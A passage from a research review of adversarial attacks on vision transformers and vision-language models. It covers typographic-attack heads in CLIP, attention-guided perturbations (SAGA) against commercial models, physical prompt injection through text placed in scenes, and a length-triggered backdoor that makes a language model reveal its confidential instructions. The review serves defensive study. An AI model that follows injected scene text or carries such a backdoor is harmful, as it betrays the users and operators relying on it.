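If several heads attend to the same things, an attack on one may also work on the others. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, compared the six heads in the last layer of DeiT-S with those of a version adversarially trained on images with bounded perturbations. In the ordinary model, the class token's attention maps were mostly sparse and similar across heads. In the adversarially trained model, attention concentrated on the object, and different heads attended to different parts of it.

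An averaged map therefore loses less information in the ordinary model than in the adversarially trained one. But Croce and Hein compared the maps by eye, for a few images and one layer. Even heads with similar maps may have different query and key matrices, so the same adversarial token would not necessarily draw attention in all of them.

Heads that attend to the same place can also pass on different information from it, because each has its own value matrix. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the heads' outputs rather than where they attend in CLIP, a family of models that learn to match images with captions. The outputs of different heads were roughly uncorrelated in the last fifth of the layers.

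### The heads that read text

The clearest evidence that particular heads are vulnerable comes from typographic attacks, in which misleading words in an image change the model's answer. For example, CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" appears over it. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced this effect to a small number of heads.

They first trained simple classifiers to read either the object or the written word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the model. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

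To find the heads responsible, they added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of the class token's attention went to it. For each head *h*, they calculated

$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in \mathrm{text}}A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)},$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the class token's attention to image token *t* in photograph *x*. Both sums leave out the attention that the class token gives to itself. In the base-sized model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the layers. The sharp rise in information about the word came only after these heads.

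A head with a high score attends to text but may not affect the model's answer. Hufe and colleagues therefore tested the heads in descending order of score by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head switched off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. In five CLIP models of different sizes, accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with misleading text rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on the unaltered photographs changed by less than one point.

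Another test left the heads on but varied how much the class token attended to itself and how much to the image. The attack grew stronger as these heads attended more to the image. This is good evidence that the heads carry the misleading signal, but it does not isolate the text, because the change scales attention to every image token by the same factor.

One head's attention can help detect the attack. In the base-sized model, the highest-scoring head gave more total attention to an image with added text than to one without in 88.7% of pairs. Some apparent errors were not errors, because the supposedly text-free images included watermarks and copyright notices. Averaging over all heads would dilute this signal.

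Liu and colleagues found text-reading heads without labelled images by breaking each head's output into simpler features and looking at which images activated each one. Features for objects responded to images that looked alike, while features for text responded to images with little in common except writing. Their clarity score measures how alike a feature's images are, so a low score suggests a text-reading head. A second score, text attribution, measures how much a feature depends on the image tokens that contain text. They then moved all of the class token's attention to itself in the heads they selected.

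The table compares average accuracy over five CLIP models. The last three columns are sets of images with misleading text.

| Method | Unaltered images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify, matched comparison | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Dyslexify, original results with more data | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
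| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity score, only when a head is unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Three ways of choosing heads all recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the result does not depend on any one method. The newer methods are clearly better on Disentangling, but the original Dyslexify results are slightly better on PAINT.

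The last row uses a test for each head that takes into account more than its attention. Liu and colleagues measure the length of the vector that head *h* adds to the class token,

$$\varphi_h(x)=\Big\lVert\Big(\sum_t A_{h,t}(x)\,v_t^h\Big)W_O^h\Big\rVert ,$$

and switch off a selected head only if this length is unusually high compared with its normal range on images without text. Here the sum includes the class token. The measure ignores a head that attends strongly to a token with a tiny value vector, which an attention map would show as important. In the largest model, this reduced the cost on unaltered images from 2.9 points to 0.4.

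These interventions protect the class token, but many vision-language models also use the image tokens, which may still carry the misleading text. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that intervening on selected parts of the image encoder also helped several vision-language models answer questions about images with misleading text.

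Text may be a special case because CLIP has heads that specialise in reading it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also found heads that responded strongly to misleading text, but it found no consistent pattern for other images that tend to fool models. Switching off some single heads changed accuracy on those other images by more than 15%, so a head can strongly affect accuracy even if its response doesn't reliably indicate an attack.

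### How much attention can amplify a change

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if tokens can be arbitrarily large. For example, a token whose numbers are all zero has a query that matches every key equally, so its output is the average of all the values. If the other tokens are very different from each other, a tiny change to this token shifts its attention weights strongly toward some of them, and its output changes a lot. In the one-dimensional case, doubling the spread of the tokens quadruples this effect.

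Kim and colleagues needed to prove this for only one head, because the output of several heads is a linear combination of their individual outputs. One head is therefore enough to make the whole attention step unbounded in theory. In practice, normalisation keeps the tokens within a limited range, so the constant is finite.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that, for tokens in a limited range, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$, where *n* is the number of tokens. Attention can reach this rate of growth when a fixed fraction of the tokens attend to the same token, as in attention capture. Suppose all 197 tokens attend only to one token, and its value moves by a distance of 1. If the attention weights stay fixed, all 197 outputs also move by 1, for a combined change of $\sqrt{197}\approx 14$. With evenly spread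 attention, each output moves by only 1/197, and the combined change is about 0.07, or 1/197 of the change under capture.

Castin and colleagues also measured the amplification in language models. On ordinary text, it generally grew more slowly, at about $n^{1/4}$, though in a trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$. With tokens specially constructed inside the model, it grew at about $\sqrt n$, but this does not show that an attacker could produce such tokens from words or pixels.

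For several heads, Castin and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{all heads})\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert W_O^h\rVert\,\mathrm{Lip}(\text{head }h).$$

Each extra head adds a term, so the upper bound can rise with the number of heads. The true value reaches this bound only if all the heads are most sensitive to the same change and their outputs shift in the same direction. Castin and colleagues leave a more precise estimate for future work.

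*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives another bound that combines the heads through the square root of a sum of squares. If all heads are equally sensitive and the matrix sizes stay fixed, going from 3 to 12 heads quadruples the first bound but only doubles the second. Neither figure measures how much the actual sensitivity changes.

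### Whether more heads make a model weaker

ViT-T, ViT-S and ViT-B have 3, 6 and 12 heads per layer. The largest model is often harder to attack than the smallest, which suggests that more heads do not in themselves make a model weaker. Under the ordinary attack with momentum from Lovisotto and colleagues, robust accuracy was 0.0% for ViT-T and 3.1% for ViT-B, and DeiT-T likewise did much worse than DeiT-B.

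This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads, because the larger models also have wider tokens and many more parameters. The attacks may also have been too weak to show how vulnerable the larger models are. The strongest attack by Lovisotto and colleagues left DeiT-B with 13.1% accuracy, while Croce and Hein reduced it to 0% using a different loss and optimiser, with the patch at the same fixed position.

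Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, came closer to testing the number of heads alone. They trained versions of DeiT-Ti with 1 to 12 heads, keeping the total width at 192 numbers per token, and attacked each model with a bounded perturbation made in a single gradient step.

| Heads | Numbers per head | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
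| 1 | 192 | 69.0% | 17.6% |
| 2 | 96 | 71.7% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 48 | 73.1% | 22.8% |
| 6 | 32 | 73.4% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 24 | 73.9% | 25.2% |
| 12 | 16 | 73.5% | 24.7% |

Robust accuracy rose with the number of heads up to eight, then levelled off. The model with one head kept 26% of its ordinary accuracy under attack and the model with eight kept 34%, so better ordinary accuracy explains only part of the gain. Mao and colleagues suggest that more heads give the model a more complete view of the image, as long as the heads do not become redundant.

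The number of heads seems to explain little of the difference in robustness between small and large models. The standard DeiT-Ti, with three heads, had a robust accuracy of 22.3% under the same attack, only 2.4 points below the twelve-head version. DeiT-B, which also has twelve heads but is much larger, reached 46.4%.

*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) found a similar trend in Swin models trained with different numbers of heads. Models with more heads scored better on the paper's own measure of robustness, which does not involve adversarial patches.

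Neither experiment tests attention capture. In Mao and colleagues' models, each head became narrower as the number of heads rose, and in the theoretical setting of Lovisotto and colleagues, narrower heads are harder to capture. Going from 192 dimensions per head to 16 would reduce the attacker's maximum advantage in the logit by a factor of about 3.5. Adding heads could therefore give an attacker more heads to target but make each one harder to capture.

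Head width also affects ordinary performance. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) found that adding heads to a language model eventually hurt its performance if the heads became narrower, but kept helping if their width stayed the same. A fair test of whether more heads make attention easier to capture would likewise fix head width and token width, vary only the number of heads, and attack each model with an adversarial patch optimised to draw attention.

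## Studies that alter positional encodings

Researchers can alter a model's positional encodings without changing the input image. These experiments show that vision transformers depend heavily on positional encodings, but the results are much less useful to an attacker deciding where to place adversarial content.

### Giving a model false positions

In *PE-Attack*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that positional encodings are a weakness of transformers in general. Their attack misleads a trained model by giving it incorrect positional information. They also develop ways to corrupt the input that they say apply to many transformer variants. Their experiments cover time series, language and images, and they conclude that the weakness could be universal and transferable.

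How much this matters for images depends on whether an attacker can change the positions. Some time-series models take timestamps as part of their input, so anyone who supplies the data can falsify them. Someone who supplies only pixels to an image classifier cannot falsify positions directly, so the attack would work only if altered pixels could have the same effect.

Developers can also use false positions to improve a model. The training method in *AdPE* (2023) hides parts of each image and has the model reconstruct them, while altering the position vectors or coordinates to make this as hard as possible. The model then can't fill the gaps by continuing the texture of neighbouring squares, so it has to learn broader features.

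### Training with and without position codes

Mannes trained vision transformers with about 22 million parameters on 100 ImageNet categories, using learned, sinusoidal, rotary or no positional encodings. Another version had positional encodings, but Mannes randomly shuffled its image tokens at every training step, so no encoding consistently corresponded to one image location.

To find out how these models organise space, Mannes measured whether tokens from nearby squares are more alike than tokens from distant ones:

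$$\mathrm{SSDC}=\rho\big(\{S_{ij}\},\{-D_{ij}\}\big).$$

$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two tokens, $D_{ij}$ is the number of rows plus columns between their squares, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation over all pairs. Neighbouring squares usually look alike, so even an untrained model without encodings scored about 0.6. Mannes therefore also shuffled the content of the test images but left the position codes in place. The score fell to nearly zero in the models trained without encodings or with shuffled tokens. It stayed well above zero with each of the three encodings, so those models partly arrange their tokens by position, regardless of what the squares show.

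The models with consistent position codes also lost a smaller share of their normal accuracy on damaged images. Mannes calls this share fragility, so a model that drops from 80% to 40% has a fragility of 0.5.

| Training | Heavy JPEG compression | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Learned encoding | 0.43 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Sinusoidal encoding | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Position codes, but shuffled tokens | 0.66 | 0.25 |
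| No encoding | 0.66 | 0.30 |

Under JPEG compression, position codes that the model could not tie to fixed places were no better than having no position codes. In a separate test, Mannes weakened the learned position vectors of a trained model. Fragility rose from 0.43 to 0.60 at half strength and to 0.65 at a tenth. Mannes acknowledges that some of this rise may come from giving the model vectors of a size not used in its training.

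Compression and blur damage the whole image and are not tailored to the model, whereas an attacker searches for the pixels that do the most harm. Mannes makes no claims about adversarial changes, and the experiments do not compare positions in the grid.

### A proof that seems to point the other way

In *Impact of Positional Encoding*, He and Xing (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a one-layer, one-head transformer that receives several worked examples of a linear relationship, then predicts the answer for a new input. They bound its generalization gap, the difference between its error on new tasks and its error on its training tasks.

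In their analysis, trainable position codes add a term to the upper bound, and an attack makes this term larger:

$$\text{without attack: }\frac{C\sqrt d}{\sqrt m},\qquad \text{under attack: }\frac{C\sqrt d+C\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here *d* is the number of input variables, *m* is the number of training prompts, $\varepsilon$ is the total size of the attacker's changes, and *C* limits how far the position codes can shift the relationship the model infers. An attack also multiplies the whole bound by a factor that grows with $\varepsilon$.

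The extra term is small in the simulated settings. With five input variables, it increases what the position codes add to the upper bound by less than 1% at $\varepsilon=0.02$ and by 13% at $\varepsilon=0.3$, before the multiplication. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the real gap is larger, but the simulations support this. After training on 309 tasks, the model with trainable codes had a larger gap than the one without, both with and without an attack. Rotary encoding, which has no trainable positional parameters, behaved much like no encoding.

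This is compatible with Mannes's results because position has a different role in the two tasks. The order of the examples does not affect the answer to a linear regression, so trainable position codes only give the model more ways to overfit. In a photograph, the arrangement of the squares is informative and can help the model when compression has destroyed their texture.

The studies also use different measures. For example, a model that scores 90% on training images and 70% on new ones would have a larger generalization gap than one that scores 60% and 55%, but it would still be the better model. In addition, He and Xing optimise their attack against the model, while Mannes applies the same corruption to every model.

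He and Xing suggest that disturbing positional information could become a greater threat than disturbing content as attacks grow stronger. Their attack does not test this, because it changes only the examples' input values, not the position codes. Neither they nor Mannes tested adversarial patches on vision transformers that differ only in their encodings, so it remains unclear whether encodings make these models easier to attack.

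### Mirroring only the position code

Cui and colleagues isolate the effect of position more directly in vision-language models. They ask a model whether one object is to the left or right of another, then reverse the order of the column codes inside the image encoder, so the leftmost square gets the rightmost square's code and so on, while the pixels stay the same. If the model then answers as it does for a real mirror image, changing the position codes is enough to change its answer.

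The last three rows of the table cover only questions that a model answers correctly for both the original image and its real mirror image.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer matches the answer for the flipped image | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Answer matches it after mirroring the encoder's column codes | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Left–right answers changed by this edit | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
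| Up–down answers changed by this edit | 5.1% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| Left–right answers changed by mirroring column positions in the language model | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The effect appears with learned vectors, rotary encoding and a combination of the two. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose encoder has 32 layers, it comes from the four layers where squares can attend across the whole image. Mirroring the codes in those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring them in all 32, while mirroring them in the other 28 changed only 6.7% of answers.

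With only two possible answers, however, anything that confuses the model can look like a reversal. Shifting the codes sideways by half the grid does not mirror them, but it also changed 78% to 84% of the left–right answers. Cui and colleagues therefore tried random rearrangements of the columns. Rearrangements that reversed the order of the two objects changed 60% to 74% of the answers, compared with 19% to 50% for those that kept it. So the answers tend to follow the order in the position code, but disruption causes part of the effect.

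The language model's position numbers seem to matter little for telling left from right as long as the encoder's position codes are intact. The evidence for this is weak in Qwen2.5-VL, because mirroring the numbers hardly changes the rotation angles. The same edit changes the angles much more in InternVL3, and it still altered few answers. But the language model can use order in other cases. When Cui and colleagues split each image into two tiles and swapped them, InternVL3-2B's left–right accuracy fell from 66.7% to 63.0%.

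These results could occur even if every part of the image were equally vulnerable. Mirroring the positional encodings is close to moving each patch's content to the opposite side of the image, so a model that distinguishes left from right should change its answer. An attacker who can change only the pixels could get a similar result by flipping the image, but the new answer would then be correct for the flipped image.

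### Do language models favour image tokens near the text?

The best evidence for a preference that depends on location rather than content comes from the language model inside vision-language models. LLaVA-1.5, for example, turns an image into 24 rows of 24 tokens and places them row by row before the user's question, so the bottom-right token is next to the question and the top-left token is 576 places away.

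Rotary encoding can favour the nearer tokens. Suppose that a query and a key point in the same direction in every pair of numbers, and that all the pairs have the same length. Their score at a distance $\Delta$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{2}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d/2}\cos(\Delta\,\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=10000^{-2(i-1)/d}.$$

In a head with 128 dimensions, this average is 0.97 at a distance of 1 and 0.23 at a distance of 576. Researchers call this decline long-term decay. It is only a tendency, because the score can rise with distance when a trained model's queries and keys point in different directions. Researchers therefore have to measure whether real models favour the bottom of the image.

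Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-LLaVA*, found such a pattern in LLaVA-1.5. On average across about 3,000 questions, most of the information that reached the question came from the lower right of the image. They renumbered the image tokens so that all four corners count as starting points, which improved accuracy by 6.7 points on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in the image. *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) had earlier renumbered the tokens in concentric squares. But both methods also change which tokens can attend to which, so their gains do not isolate the effect of rotary encoding.

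Research on token pruning gives a clearer effect size. Pruning speeds up a model by discarding image tokens that seem unimportant, often those that receive little attention from the last text token. Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, kept the top quarter of tokens after the third layer of a model built on Llama 2. On average, these tokens lay 80.7% of the way down the image, whereas an even selection would average about 50%. The bias toward the bottom was weaker in later layers. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar bias toward late tokens across 8,910 POPE samples, and *ASAP* (2026) found that bottom tokens received too much attention whatever they showed.

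Endo and colleagues then left rotary encoding out of the ranking score but kept it in the rest of the model. The average score on object-location tests rose from 5.9 to 16.7 when they pruned tokens after layer 3, and from 23.3 to 27.3 when they pruned after layer 8. This suggests that rotary encoding caused much of the bias in the early layers. Keeping evenly spaced tokens still scored higher, at 28.0 and 30.3, so the corrected attention scores were a poor guide to which parts of the image mattered for this task.

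*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that the same correction, removing rotary encoding, did not consistently improve results. It also found that LLaVA-1.5 attends too much to blank padding. Padding fills the margins of pictures that are not square, so a response to the padding's content can look like a bias toward an edge.

### Removing the position effect between text and image

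A newer experiment separates two uses of position inside the language model: how image tokens relate to each other and how text relates to the image. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, show why a single set of coordinates can't do this. For a text token *x* and two squares *a* and *b*, the rotations satisfy

$$R(b-a)=R(a-x)^{\top}R(b-x).$$

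If two image tokens have the same rotation relative to a text token, they also have no position relative to each other. Liu and colleagues therefore give each image token two sets of coordinates. The image tokens all share one row and column when text attends to them, and keep their real coordinates when they attend to each other.

They tested this on released Qwen3-VL models without retraining. Grounding means drawing a box around a described object, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

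| Test and position information | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General visual questions, original model | 70.3 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| General visual questions, none between text and image | 70.5 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| Grounding, original model | 82.4 | 87.1 | 86.1 |
| Grounding, none between text and image | 82.5 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Grounding, none between image tokens | 18.5 | 16.3 | 5.3 |

If rotary encoding strongly distorted attention from text to the image in these models, removing the distortion should have changed the results more than it did. Liu and colleagues do not report results by location, so the average could still combine gains at some locations with losses at others.

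The collapse in the last row does not necessarily contradict the finding by Cui and colleagues that the language model's position numbers hardly affect left–right answers, because drawing an exact box needs more precise positions than choosing a side, and removing codes is a different edit from mirroring them. The collapse also shows only that these particular models had learned to rely on the codes, not that the task requires them. When Liu and colleagues trained new models without position information between image tokens, grounding fell only from 82.5% to 82.2% in the 2B model and from 86.4% to 85.9% in the 4B model.

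Training without position effects between text and image raised the share of grounding boxes with an overlap of at least 0.9 by 1.2 points in both models, averaged over three runs. With two other versions of rotary encoding, the gain was between 1.4 and 9.1 points, but each was tested in only a single run. These effects therefore seem to hurt grounding slightly in some designs and more in others.

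### The same picture in nine places

A model may attend more to the bottom of an image without understanding that part better. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 captioned pictures and placed each among eight unrelated pictures in a three-by-three grid. They asked whether any picture in the grid matched the caption, and repeated the question with the matching picture in each of the nine positions.

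The table averages their accuracy figures by row, taking the nine positions in reading order.

| Model | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Best minus worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 75.0% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9% | 72.0% | 70.5% | 8.3 points |
| Gemma3n-E4B | 90.3% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 4.9 points |
| InternVL3-8B | 84.3% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 5.2 points |
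| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.2% | 83.0% | 83.3% | 4.2 points |

With 10,000 pictures per position, the standard error of each position's accuracy is below half a percentage point, so position clearly affects accuracy. But only Qwen2.5-VL is most accurate in the bottom row. Three of the other models do clearly better in the top row, the opposite of the pattern rotary decay would produce if it determined the answers.

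Zhu and colleagues attribute the bias to causal attention, which lets each token attend only to earlier ones. The image encoder's features matched the caption about equally well in all nine positions, which suggests that the bias arises later, in the language model. However, they measured this with a single picture on a white background, which is an easier case than nine pictures together. Adding a summary of the whole image to each token reduced the variation between positions, as one would expect if early tokens lack context. It also raised accuracy considerably in some models, which may explain part of the reduction, since a model that is nearly always right has less room to vary.

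Two other studies provide evidence that causal attention matters. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) moved attention sinks within the sequence and found that they helped more at the front, where every later token can attend to them, than at the end, where rotary encoding should favour them. In prompts with several images, *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied less across positions when the images either could not attend to each other or could attend in both directions. Rotary encoding and causal attention probably both contribute, in proportions that vary by model, layer and task.

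*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) offers some evidence of horizontal preferences too. It trained tiny models on images of only 16 tokens and found that their position vectors produced attention that changed steadily from one side to the other. This is the closest evidence that an image encoder's positional encoding can itself bias attention toward one side. However, the models had to learn to tell left from right, so this pattern helped with the task, and models trained on ordinary photographs may not develop it.

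*Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that seven larger models mentioned content on the left first in 97% of cases when the prompt did not specify an order. The order of a description does not measure attention, and it could come from the usual order in the training captions. Fine-tuning on Arabic, which is read right to left, did not remove the preference.

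### Attacks that reach beyond the pixels

Some systems run the image encoder on a phone or other local device and send the image tokens to a language model in the cloud. Someone who intercepts the connection could change the tokens directly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on six models and four benchmarks in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*.

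Reordering 10% of the tokens changed accuracy by less than 2 points in 21 of the 24 combinations, although Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 19.4 points on a test of visual mathematics. This fits the results from Cui and colleagues, since the encoder has already built positional information into the tokens before the reordering. The largest drop, from 88.39% to 0.08%, came from reversing the sign of every number in the chosen tokens, which destroys their content.

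Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing which tokens to reverse based on how much the change would disturb a simplified attention calculation. This usually lowered accuracy by at most six points more than random choice did. In one case the difference was 21 points, and in four cases the attack was slightly weaker than with random choice.

An attacker who can tamper with training can use position as a trigger. A backdoored language model can behave normally until its input reaches a certain length, then reveal its confidential instructions. An ordinary conversation can eventually reach that length, so the attacker does not need to add suspicious text. The trigger works because a longer input contains later positions, which affect the model's internal calculations. This attack has been shown only for text.

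### What is left for an attacker with only pixels

An attacker who controls only the image could still try to exploit positional preferences. In some vision-language models, content near the bottom of the image receives more attention in the early layers of the language model. That could help a bounded perturbation, whose effect depends partly on the attention its region already receives. But the preference fades in later layers, and accuracy often peaks for content elsewhere in the image, so the bottom is only a guess at the best place to attack. None of these studies optimises the same adversarial content at the top and bottom of an image and compares the damage.

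None of these studies uses a learned encoding to choose which image region to attack. With public weights, a researcher could use the position terms from the four-term expansion to estimate how much attention each place would receive regardless of content, and rank the places accordingly. The researcher could then test whether the ranking helps by optimising the same kind of adversarial patch at the highest- and lowest-ranked places on the same images. In DeiT-tiny, which has learned position vectors, the gain would probably be small, because Gu and colleagues found similar success rates across the grid.

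## Tests on vision-language models and in physical scenes

An attention map from a public model can help an attacker make commercial vision-language models misdescribe a photograph. But choosing regions with the map works only a few percentage points better than choosing them at random, and the attack is weaker if it targets only the most-attended region. For written instructions in a scene, the size and clarity of the text matter more than how much attention its location received beforehand.

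### One attention map, ten target models

SAGA, by Kwak and colleagues, is the most direct recent test of attention-guided placement. The attacker wants a model to describe a photograph as something else, such as giraffes in a zoo. SAGA changes the pixels so that three public CLIP models rate the photograph as more similar to the false description.

SAGA takes its attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that captions the unaltered photograph once. It uses the map to list regions, starting with the most attended, and then changes the pixels of one region at a time. The order matters because further work on a region achieves little once its pixels reach the 16/255 limit.

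Kwak and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs and tested them on ten models, five of them commercial. The table compares SAGA with the better of two earlier attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which use the same CLIP models but pick regions at random.

| Target model | Best earlier attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36% | 52% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 68% |
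| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 45% | 59% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 62% | 65% |

SAGA did better on all ten models, by 2 to 16 points. The absolute rates depend heavily on how success is defined. When Kwak and colleagues required a similarity score above 0.8 instead of 0.5, SAGA's average on four of the models fell from 49% to 19%, compared with 11% for the earlier attacks. When they counted key words from the false description instead, SAGA led on three of the four models but not on Llama 4 Maverick. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

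Before designing the attack, Kwak and colleagues checked whether attention predicts which parts of an image are sensitive to small changes. They paired each of 10 photographs with each of 5 false descriptions, sampled 20 regions for each of the 50 pairs, and made one small change in each region. In most layers of three open models, changes to regions with more attention had a larger effect on the attack's loss.

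This supports the theoretical argument that attention-guided placement should help bounded perturbations, but the evidence is limited. The 1,000 measurements come from only 10 photographs. Attention also tends to fall on the main object, and changing that object would affect most descriptions even if attention played no role. The correlation was strongest in the 17th layer of LLaVA-7B, the 6th of LLaVA-13B and the 29th of Qwen3-VL-8B, so it is unclear which layer's attention map to use for a new model.

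### Where the attention goes during the attack

The attention that a region loses under attack has to go elsewhere. Suppose that the attack changes only the logits of tokens in the attacked region *H*. Softmax then multiplies the weights of all other image tokens by the same factor, so a region *R* outside *H* gains

$$\bar a'_R-\bar a_R\approx \bar a_R\,\frac{\Delta_H}{1-m_H}.$$

Here $\bar a_R$ and $\bar a'_R$ are the average attention per token in *R* before and after the attack, $m_H$ is *H*'s share of attention before the attack, and $\Delta_H$ is the share it lost.

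Kwak and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-VL-8B by attacking the most-attended tenth of each photograph. Their averages per token, multiplied by the number of tokens, put that tenth's share of the attention at about 39% before the attack and 20% after it. The factor $\Delta_H/(1-m_H)$ is therefore about 0.20/0.61, or 0.32, so attention to every other region should rise by about 32%.

| Part of the image | Share before | Share predicted | Share measured |
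|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended tenth, under attack | 39% | – | 20% |
| Next tenth | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Remaining four fifths | 51% | 68% | 65% |

The formula works fairly well on these averages. Each token in the next tenth gains about 2.5 times as much attention as a token in the remaining four fifths of the image, which is why Kwak and colleagues send the attack there next. But the remaining four fifths still gets about three quarters of the released attention in total, because it is much larger.

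They also report a correlation of 0.41 between the predicted and measured average gain over the whole area outside the attacked region. This is hard to interpret because any attention that leaves the region must move outside it, so by their definitions the predicted and measured gains should be identical for every photograph. Their separate correlations for the next tenth (0.36) and the remaining area (0.70) are more informative, although the fixed total of attention also contributes to the second.

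The attacked region loses half of its attention, the opposite of attention capture. The perturbation probably weakens the features that attracted attention, and SAGA has no loss term to restore it. A bounded perturbation can therefore change a model's description while reducing attention to the altered pixels.

### High-attention, random and low-attention regions

To find out how much the map contributes, Kwak and colleagues kept the schedule the same and replaced the most-attended regions with random or little-attended ones. They report no sampling errors, so the last column estimates the sampling error of the gap between high-attention and random regions, using the formula applied earlier to Patch-Fool and assuming 1,000 independent images for each success rate.

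| Target model | High attention | Random | Low attention | High minus random | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.8% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 4.6 points | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.8% | 62.9% | 60.5% | 1.9 points | 2.1 |

The advantage over random regions is about two standard errors on Gemini-2.5-Flash and less than one on Qwen3-VL-235B. The gap between high- and low-attention regions is somewhat clearer, at 2.5 and 2.0 standard errors respectively. The true standard errors are probably smaller if all three versions used the same photographs. But the two models presumably received the same altered photographs, so their results are not independent tests.

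Attention probably helps, but it explains less than a third of SAGA's lead over earlier attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash. With random regions, the attack succeeded in 47.2% of cases, 11 points more than the best earlier attack, and with low-attention regions it succeeded in 46.2%. Much of the improvement must come from the schedule, which keeps the attack on one region for several steps before moving on. Changing the number of stages or regions in the schedule lowered average success on four models by up to 7 points, a larger drop than choosing regions at random caused on either model.

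When Kwak and colleagues applied all the steps to a single high-attention region, the attack's average success rate on four models fell from 49% to 35%. On Gemini-2.5-Flash it fell from 52% to 31%, well below the 47% for a sequence of random regions. The earlier attacks averaged about 39% on the same four models without any map. An attacker who changed only the region that gets the most attention would therefore do worse than one who spread the changes at random.

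The model that supplies the map also matters. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, a map from Qwen3-VL-8B gave 65% success, while maps from LLaVA-13B and LLaVA-7B gave 63% and 61%, no better than random regions. Against LLaVA-7B, the LLaVA maps did better, with 69% to 71% success compared with 67% for the Qwen map. Kwak and colleagues conclude that attention maps capture weaknesses common to many models. The differences are small, but they suggest that a map loses much of its value when it comes from a different model family than the target.

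### Written instructions in a scene

An attacker can also put readable text in an image and rely on the model to follow it as an instruction. Two studies from 2026 use nearly opposite methods to choose where the text goes.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) place adversarial text where CLIP attends most. They average the class token's attention in CLIP's last layer over all heads and a series of video frames, then choose the most-attended place that an attacker could realistically reach. The text appears on an ordinary object, such as a paper bag or a poster. They tested ten models, all now old, in two simulators and six of them on a small camera-equipped vehicle, and counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained a particular word. Most success rates in the simulators were above 70%, though Claude 3.5 Haiku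 followed the text in only 16% to 35% of cases.

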